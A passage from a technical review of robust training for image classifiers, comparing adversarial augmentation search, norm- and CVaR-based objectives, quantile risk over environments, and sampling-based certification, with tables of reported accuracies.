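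To make a network robust, Volpi and Murino run the search repeatedly during training and add the damaging sequences it finds to the set used for augmentation. Earlier sequences stay in the set when the search finds new ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over six training runs.

| Training | Original images | Worst found by random search | Worst found by evolution |
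|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| Random augmentation | 99.3 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Augmentation found by random search | 99.2 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Augmentation found by evolution | 99.3 | 97.9 | 97.7 |

Random augmentation provides most of the improvement. Searching reduces the remaining errors under the worst sequence by about two thirds, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original images. Evolutionary search finds weaknesses in a fixed network faster than random search does, but it produced no better training data.

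Training and testing used the same list of operations. In a separate test with random changes in hue and brightness, the networks trained with searched sequences scored 97.1% and 97.4%, slightly below both random augmentation (98.5%) and ordinary training (97.9%). An earlier worst-case method by Volpi and colleagues, which trains on invented distributions near the original one, scored only 17.7% under the evolutionary search, evidently because its distributions didn't cover these colour changes.

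### Rewarding a policy for raising the loss

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, learn the sampler itself. They keep AutoAugment's controller and its 16 operations but reward a policy for raising the training loss of the final network. With $w$ for the network's weights and $\omega$ for the controller's parameters, the two optimise the same quantity in opposite directions:

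$$\min_w\ \max_\omega\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\omega}\bigl[\mathrm{loss}(y,g_w(\tau(x)))\bigr]$$

At the start of each epoch, the controller draws $M$ policies. The program augments every batch once with each policy, trains the network on all $M$ versions together, and keeps a moving average of the loss under each policy. At the end of the epoch, it normalises these averages and uses them as rewards in a REINFORCE update, which makes the policies with higher losses more likely. The search needs no child models because it uses losses from the network's own training.

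Zhang and colleagues remove the probability of each operation from the search space, because an operation that applies only sometimes would take longer to show its effect. This leaves about $1.1\times10^{22}$ policies. On ImageNet, the controller chose stronger operations as training went on. It also used more geometric operations than AutoAugment.

The method took about a twelfth of AutoAugment's computation on ImageNet. It still takes more computation than ordinary training because the network processes every image $M$ times per epoch. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.4%, which is about 1.8 points higher than with AutoAugment, and the best network on CIFAR-10 had an error of 1.36%. The adversarial choice of policies may not explain these gains. When Müller and Hutter gave TrivialAugment the same number of copies per image, it matched the method on both CIFAR datasets.

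It's also unclear how adversarial the policies are. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) points out that REINFORCE is noisy and that the most damaging policy changes as the network does. Even with a perfect controller, the network would minimise the average loss over the $M$ drawn policies, not the largest.

The approach remains in use, for example in the garlic-seedling detector of Lee and colleagues from 2026.

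### Protecting the label from the adversary

An image that nobody could recognise has a high loss under any model, so adversarial search, which looks for high losses, favours transformations that destroy the label. A search rewarded for accuracy penalises these transformations.

In principle, the search could accept only transformations that leave a human's answer unchanged. Volpi and Murino state this condition but leave enforcing it to future work. They rely instead on short sequences and a list of colour and contrast changes. Zhang and colleagues keep all operations within a moderate range, mainly so that training converges. In both cases, whether the human's answer is preserved depends on the person who writes the list of operations.

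The results of Volpi and Murino suggest that their list was safe. Networks trained with searched sequences were nearly 98% accurate under the worst of 10,000 random sequences, whereas no network could have scored much above 10% on a sequence that erased the digits. This check works only after training has succeeded, because a low score could mean either that the network was weak or that the images were unreadable.

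MaxUp has no learned adversary, but it amplifies the flaws in an augmentation policy. Suppose 1% of draws destroy the label and those copies always have the highest loss. Ordinary augmentation would train on a ruined image 1% of the time. Training on the worst of four draws would do so about 4% of the time, and on the worst of 100 draws about 63% of the time. A policy that is safe enough for ordinary augmentation may therefore cause problems when training uses only the worst of several draws.

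### Norms between the mean and the maximum

The other approach leaves the sampling distribution alone and changes how the losses are combined. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, replace the mean with a norm. For a random perturbation $\delta$ with density $\mu$, the loss of an example becomes

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\bigl[\mathrm{loss}(y,g(x+\delta))^{q}\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/q}$$

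With $q=1$, this is the ordinary mean. As $q$ grows, high losses count for more, and for a smooth loss the result approaches the maximum. In the example with 100 versions, $q=2$ gives the root mean square, 0.51, and $q=10$ gives 3.15.

The formula is simple, but random draws estimate it badly when $q$ is large, because a few rare losses dominate the result. Rice and colleagues therefore sample from a series of distributions that increasingly favour high losses:

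$$p_t(\delta)\ \propto\ \mathrm{loss}(y,g(x+\delta))^{t}\,\mu(\delta)$$

The exponent $t$ rises in equal steps from 0, which is plain random sampling, to $q$. In the example, the bad version has a probability of 1% at $t=0$, about 50% at $t=1.2$ and 96% at $t=2$. The estimate of the norm is the geometric mean of the losses sampled along the way. This works because the derivative of $\log\mathbb{E}_\mu[\mathrm{loss}^t]$ with respect to $t$ is the average of $\log\mathrm{loss}$ under $p_t$. Averaging log-losses over the path from 0 to $q$ therefore gives the logarithm of the norm.

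The program draws from $p_t$ using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one perturbation to the next and tends to stay where the loss is high. It follows gradients when they exist and otherwise takes random steps. The method can still miss a small region of high loss if no step reaches it.

The table gives estimated losses on CIFAR-10 for networks trained in three ways. The perturbations change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column uses a direct gradient search for the maximum.

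| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training with random perturbations gives the lowest loss for $q$ up to 10, and adversarial training gives the lowest from $q=100$. Which network is more robust therefore depends on how rare a failure has to be before it can be ignored. Plain sampling would have hidden much of this dependence, because it estimates the ordinary network's loss at $q=1{,}000$ as 1.22 instead of 4.99.

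Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, changes of scale and crops on 1,000 images. Random augmentation lowered the average loss from 0.44 to 0.19 and the highest loss found from 5.6 to 2.0. The latter is a drop of almost two thirds, compared with about a fifth for pixel perturbations. A few numbers describe a rotation, a crop and a change of scale, so random draws can cover the possible transformations far better than the possible changes to thousands of independent pixels.

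Training with these norms is harder than measuring them. On handwritten digits, Rice and colleagues compared their sampler with plain random sampling, using about 50 iterations per example for each. With $q=1{,}000$, their sampler reduced the loss under attack from 3.49 to 1.65 without raising the average loss. But with $q=10$, it did worse than plain sampling on both measures. On CIFAR-10, the computation needed for reliable estimates made training difficult, and they leave open how best to train large networks.

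The tilted loss, $\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}[e^{t\,\mathrm{loss}}]$, also moves smoothly from the mean to the maximum as $t$ increases from 0. Its gradient weights each version in proportion to $e^{t\,\mathrm{loss}}$, so in the example with $t=1$ the bad version gets 58% of the weight. *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (2021) minimises the highest loss over the possible weightings of the augmented versions. It computes the weights in closed form and reports better accuracy on image and language tasks.

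### Robustness to all but a small fraction

Neither $q$ nor $t$ has an obvious practical meaning. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a parameter that does, the fraction $\rho$ of perturbations under which failure is acceptable. For a classifier $h$ that is simply right or wrong, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\bigl\{\mathbb{P}_{\delta}[h(x+\delta)\ne y]>\rho\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

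An image counts as an error only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbed versions fool the classifier. For general losses, the corresponding quantity is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of the loss, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$.

A quantile is awkward to optimise because it doesn't depend on how bad the excluded cases are. In the example, the 95th percentile is 0.1 whether the bad version has a loss of 5 or 5,000. Robey and colleagues therefore train with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of cases. It's never lower than the quantile, and it has a convenient formula:

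$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\min_{\alpha}\ \Bigl\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\mathrm{loss}-\alpha,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

For the worst 5% in the example, the best threshold is $\alpha=0.1$. Only the bad version exceeds it, by 4.9, so the result is $0.1+0.01\times4.9/0.05=1.08$. This equals the average of the five highest losses, which are one loss of 5 and four of 0.1. The table compares the ways of combining the 100 losses.

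| Summary of the 100 losses | Value | Weight on the bad version |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.149 | 1% |
| Worst of four draws, on average | 0.29 | 4% |
| Root mean square | 0.51 | 34% |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 1.08 | 20% |
| Maximum | 5 | 100% |

The training algorithm gives each image its own threshold. It draws $M$ random perturbations of the image, raises the threshold if more than a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and otherwise lowers it. After several rounds, it updates the network using only the losses above the threshold. Finding the threshold is a convex problem even when training the network isn't, so the search avoids the local maxima where adversarial attacks can get stuck.

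Robey and colleagues prove that ignoring a small fraction $\rho$ of perturbations can make robustness much easier to achieve. They consider two classes with Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions and perturbations of length up to $\epsilon$. The gap between the lowest probabilistically robust error and the lowest ordinary error doesn't shrink with $d$ when $\rho=0$, but it shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, again because random perturbations in many dimensions rarely point in the harmful direction. With 3,072 dimensions and $\rho=0.01$, the classifier needs a safety margin of only about $0.04\,\epsilon$. This margin gives little protection against deliberate attacks, since guarding against an adversary requires a margin of $\epsilon$.

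Their CIFAR-10 measurements fit this. Each perturbation changes every pixel by at most 8/255, and the figures are accuracies in per cent. The "99% of draws" column shows the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Original images | Random perturbation | 99% of draws | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
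| Random augmentation | 94.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
| Norm method of Rice and colleagues | 85.1 | 84.4 | 74.8 | 3.2 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| CVaR | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

CVaR training kept almost all the ordinary accuracy and was clearly best against random perturbations, but it gave no protection against attacks. Robey and colleagues claim a lead of more than six points over every baseline in the "99% of draws" column, but the best baseline, another form of adversarial training, scored 82.9%, so the lead was 5.7 points. The lead was 1.8 points on house numbers and 0.2 on handwritten digits. Random augmentation did no better than ordinary training even under the perturbations it trained on, which suggests it was a weak baseline here.

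### Misclassified images with no penalty

*It Begins with a Boundary*, by Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), identifies a flaw in this definition of robustness. If a classifier gets an original image wrong but gets nearly all its perturbed versions right, the image still counts as a success, because the share of failures is below $\rho$. Geometrically, the definition does not penalize a decision boundary with a thin spike that reaches the data point but leaves the surrounding region on the correct side.

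Their repair takes the larger of the loss on the original image and the CVaR over its perturbed versions:

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max\bigl\{\mathrm{loss}(y,h(x)),\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\rho\bigl(\mathrm{loss}(y,h(x+\delta))\bigr)\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

For example, let $\rho=0.05$, and suppose the classifier misclassifies the original input and 3% of its perturbed versions. The original definition gives a loss of 0, CVaR gives $0.03/0.05=0.6$, and the repaired version gives 1.

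With two classes, the repaired objective is the ordinary error plus a penalty for correctly classified points with too many misclassified neighbours. Bungert and colleagues interpret the penalty as a measure of the length of the decision boundary. They also show that the original CVaR objective does not reduce to ordinary training for any $\rho$, although Robey and colleagues had presented their method as a bridge between average and worst-case training. The repaired objective does approach ordinary training if its parameter can grow beyond 1. Under mild conditions, the minimum value of either objective approaches that of adversarial training as $\rho$ tends to zero. Without a further assumption about the sampling distribution, however, the classifiers themselves may not converge to an adversarially robust one.

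Bungert and colleagues tested both versions with the code and settings of Robey and colleagues. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the original method first and the repaired one second.

| $\rho$ in training | Original images | 99% of draws | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.7 / 80.7 | 70.0 / 68.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 88.3 / 88.2 | 78.3 / 78.8 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
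| 0.3 | 90.0 / 90.4 | 80.9 / 80.9 | 7.2 / 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 90.7 / 91.5 | 81.6 / 81.2 | 2.0 / 1.9 |

The repair made little difference overall. Some images were still misclassified even though most of their perturbed versions were classified correctly, and Bungert and colleagues found no strong evidence that this became rarer. They attribute this to the small number of random draws used to estimate CVaR.

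More troublingly, training with $\rho=0.01$, which targets the worst 1% of perturbations, gave the lowest accuracy in the "99% of draws" column. None of the settings came near the 88.6% that Robey and colleagues had reported. The number of draws probably matters here too, because training used only 20 at a time. One percent of 20 draws is less than one draw, so the CVaR formula returns the largest of the 20 losses. In the example with 100 versions, that largest loss has an expected value of 0.99, while the true CVaR of the worst 1% is 5. A small $\rho$ thus turns the method into a noisy version of MaxUp, which also trains on the largest of a few losses.

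Both experiments used random pixel changes. Robey and colleagues suggest extending the method to more general shifts, where the worst cases might be easier to sample because there are only a few parameters, such as an angle. In 2025, Akbar and colleagues obtained a worst-case guarantee from random draws, but only for shifts of the input in a linear model.

### Quantiles over environments

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, apply a quantile to environments instead of perturbations. They assume that training and test environments are random draws from the same distribution $Q$. If $R_e(g)$ is the expected loss of a model $g$ in environment $e$, they solve

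$$\min_{g,\,s}\ s\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{e\sim Q}\bigl[R_e(g)\le s\bigr]\ge\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the solution minimizes the loss $s$ that the model can guarantee not to exceed in 90% of environments. A single faulty camera can't dominate the optimization, whereas it could if the objective were the maximum loss.

The measured error depends on whether the quantile is taken over environments or separately for each image. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 transformations, and each image fails under exactly one transformation, a different one for each image. Every transformation then causes one error in 100 images, so the mean, maximum and every quantile of the error over transformations are 1%. Choosing the worst transformation separately for each image gives an error of 100%. If the definition of Robey and colleagues allows each image to fail under 5% of transformations,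 the error is 0.

Because training sets rarely contain more than a few environments, Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of the losses by smoothing the observed values, then minimise its $\alpha$-quantile. For a normal distribution, this quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation (1.64 for $\alpha=0.95$). As $\alpha$ approaches 1, differences between environments outweigh the mean, which favours models that do equally well in every environment. Eastwood and colleagues give conditions under which this limit recovers the causal predictor, whereas minimising the largest observed loss doesn't recover it in the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues. But three or four environments contain almost no information about the 95th percentile, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

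The method also appears in a chapter of Robey's 2024 dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, with tests on Colored MNIST, wildlife photographs, molecules and DomainBed.

### What random draws can certify

Random draws can show that failures are rare, but not that there are none. If a model fails under a transformation that the policy draws with probability 0.01, 100 independent draws miss that transformation with probability $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. Reducing this to 5% takes 299 draws. If $N$ draws produce no failure, the failure probability is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence.

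The "99% of draws" column in the tables above uses only 100 draws per image. An image passes if it fails on at most one draw, so an image that fails on 2% of all perturbations still has a 40% chance of passing.

These calculations apply only if the draws had no influence on training. A model trained on a set of transformations will usually do better on them than on new ones. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, found a way to bound the difference. Suppose training minimises the largest loss over $N$ randomly drawn transformations $t_1,\dots,t_N$:

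$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\ s\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{t_i}(\theta)\le s\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N$$

Let $n$ be the number of variables, meaning the model's parameters plus $s$, and let $V$ be the probability that a newly drawn transformation has a loss above the solution's ceiling $s$. If every $R_t$ is convex in $\theta$ and the problem has a unique solution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{n}{N+1},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{P}[V>\varepsilon]\le\frac{n}{\varepsilon\,(N+1)}$$

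To see why, draw one extra transformation and solve the problem with all $N+1$. In a convex problem with $n$ variables, at most $n$ of the constraints change the solution when removed. The extra transformation can exceed the ceiling found without it only if it is one of those $n$. All $N+1$ transformations are equally likely to be the extra one, so the chance that it exceeds the ceiling is at most $n/(N+1)$.

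A model with two parameters has $n=3$, so 300 draws keep the expected violation probability below 1%. The second inequality requires 5,999 draws for 99% confidence that the violation probability is below 5%. Campi and Garatti (2008) proved a sharper bound that requires only about 165.

This theory doesn't cover neural networks because their losses aren't convex in the weights. Without convexity, any number of the sampled transformations may affect the solution, and training may stop somewhere other than the minimum. Even if the losses were convex, the bound wouldn't be useful. The ResNet-101 that Gong and colleagues trained has about 45 million parameters, so a 1% bound would require about 4.5 billion transformations.

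Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, prove guarantees that don't need convexity. They show that the number of training examples that is enough for low error under every transformation in a known set depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class of functions can produce. The class here contains every candidate classifier combined with every transformation, and in many cases its VC dimension is not much larger than that of the classifiers alone. The guarantee covers the maximum error over the transformations rather than a quantile, but training has to find the worst transformation on the sample, which random sampling was meant to avoid.

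When the transformations are few enough to list, a simpler calculation gives a certificate for a finished model. Suppose a tester applies each of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift used by Engstrom and colleagues to the same 10,000 fresh test images. With 95% confidence, all 775 measured error rates are within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones, so the highest measured rate is also within 2.3 points of the highest true rate. This takes 7.75 million forward passes, and the certificate covers only those 775 combinations, not the angles between them.
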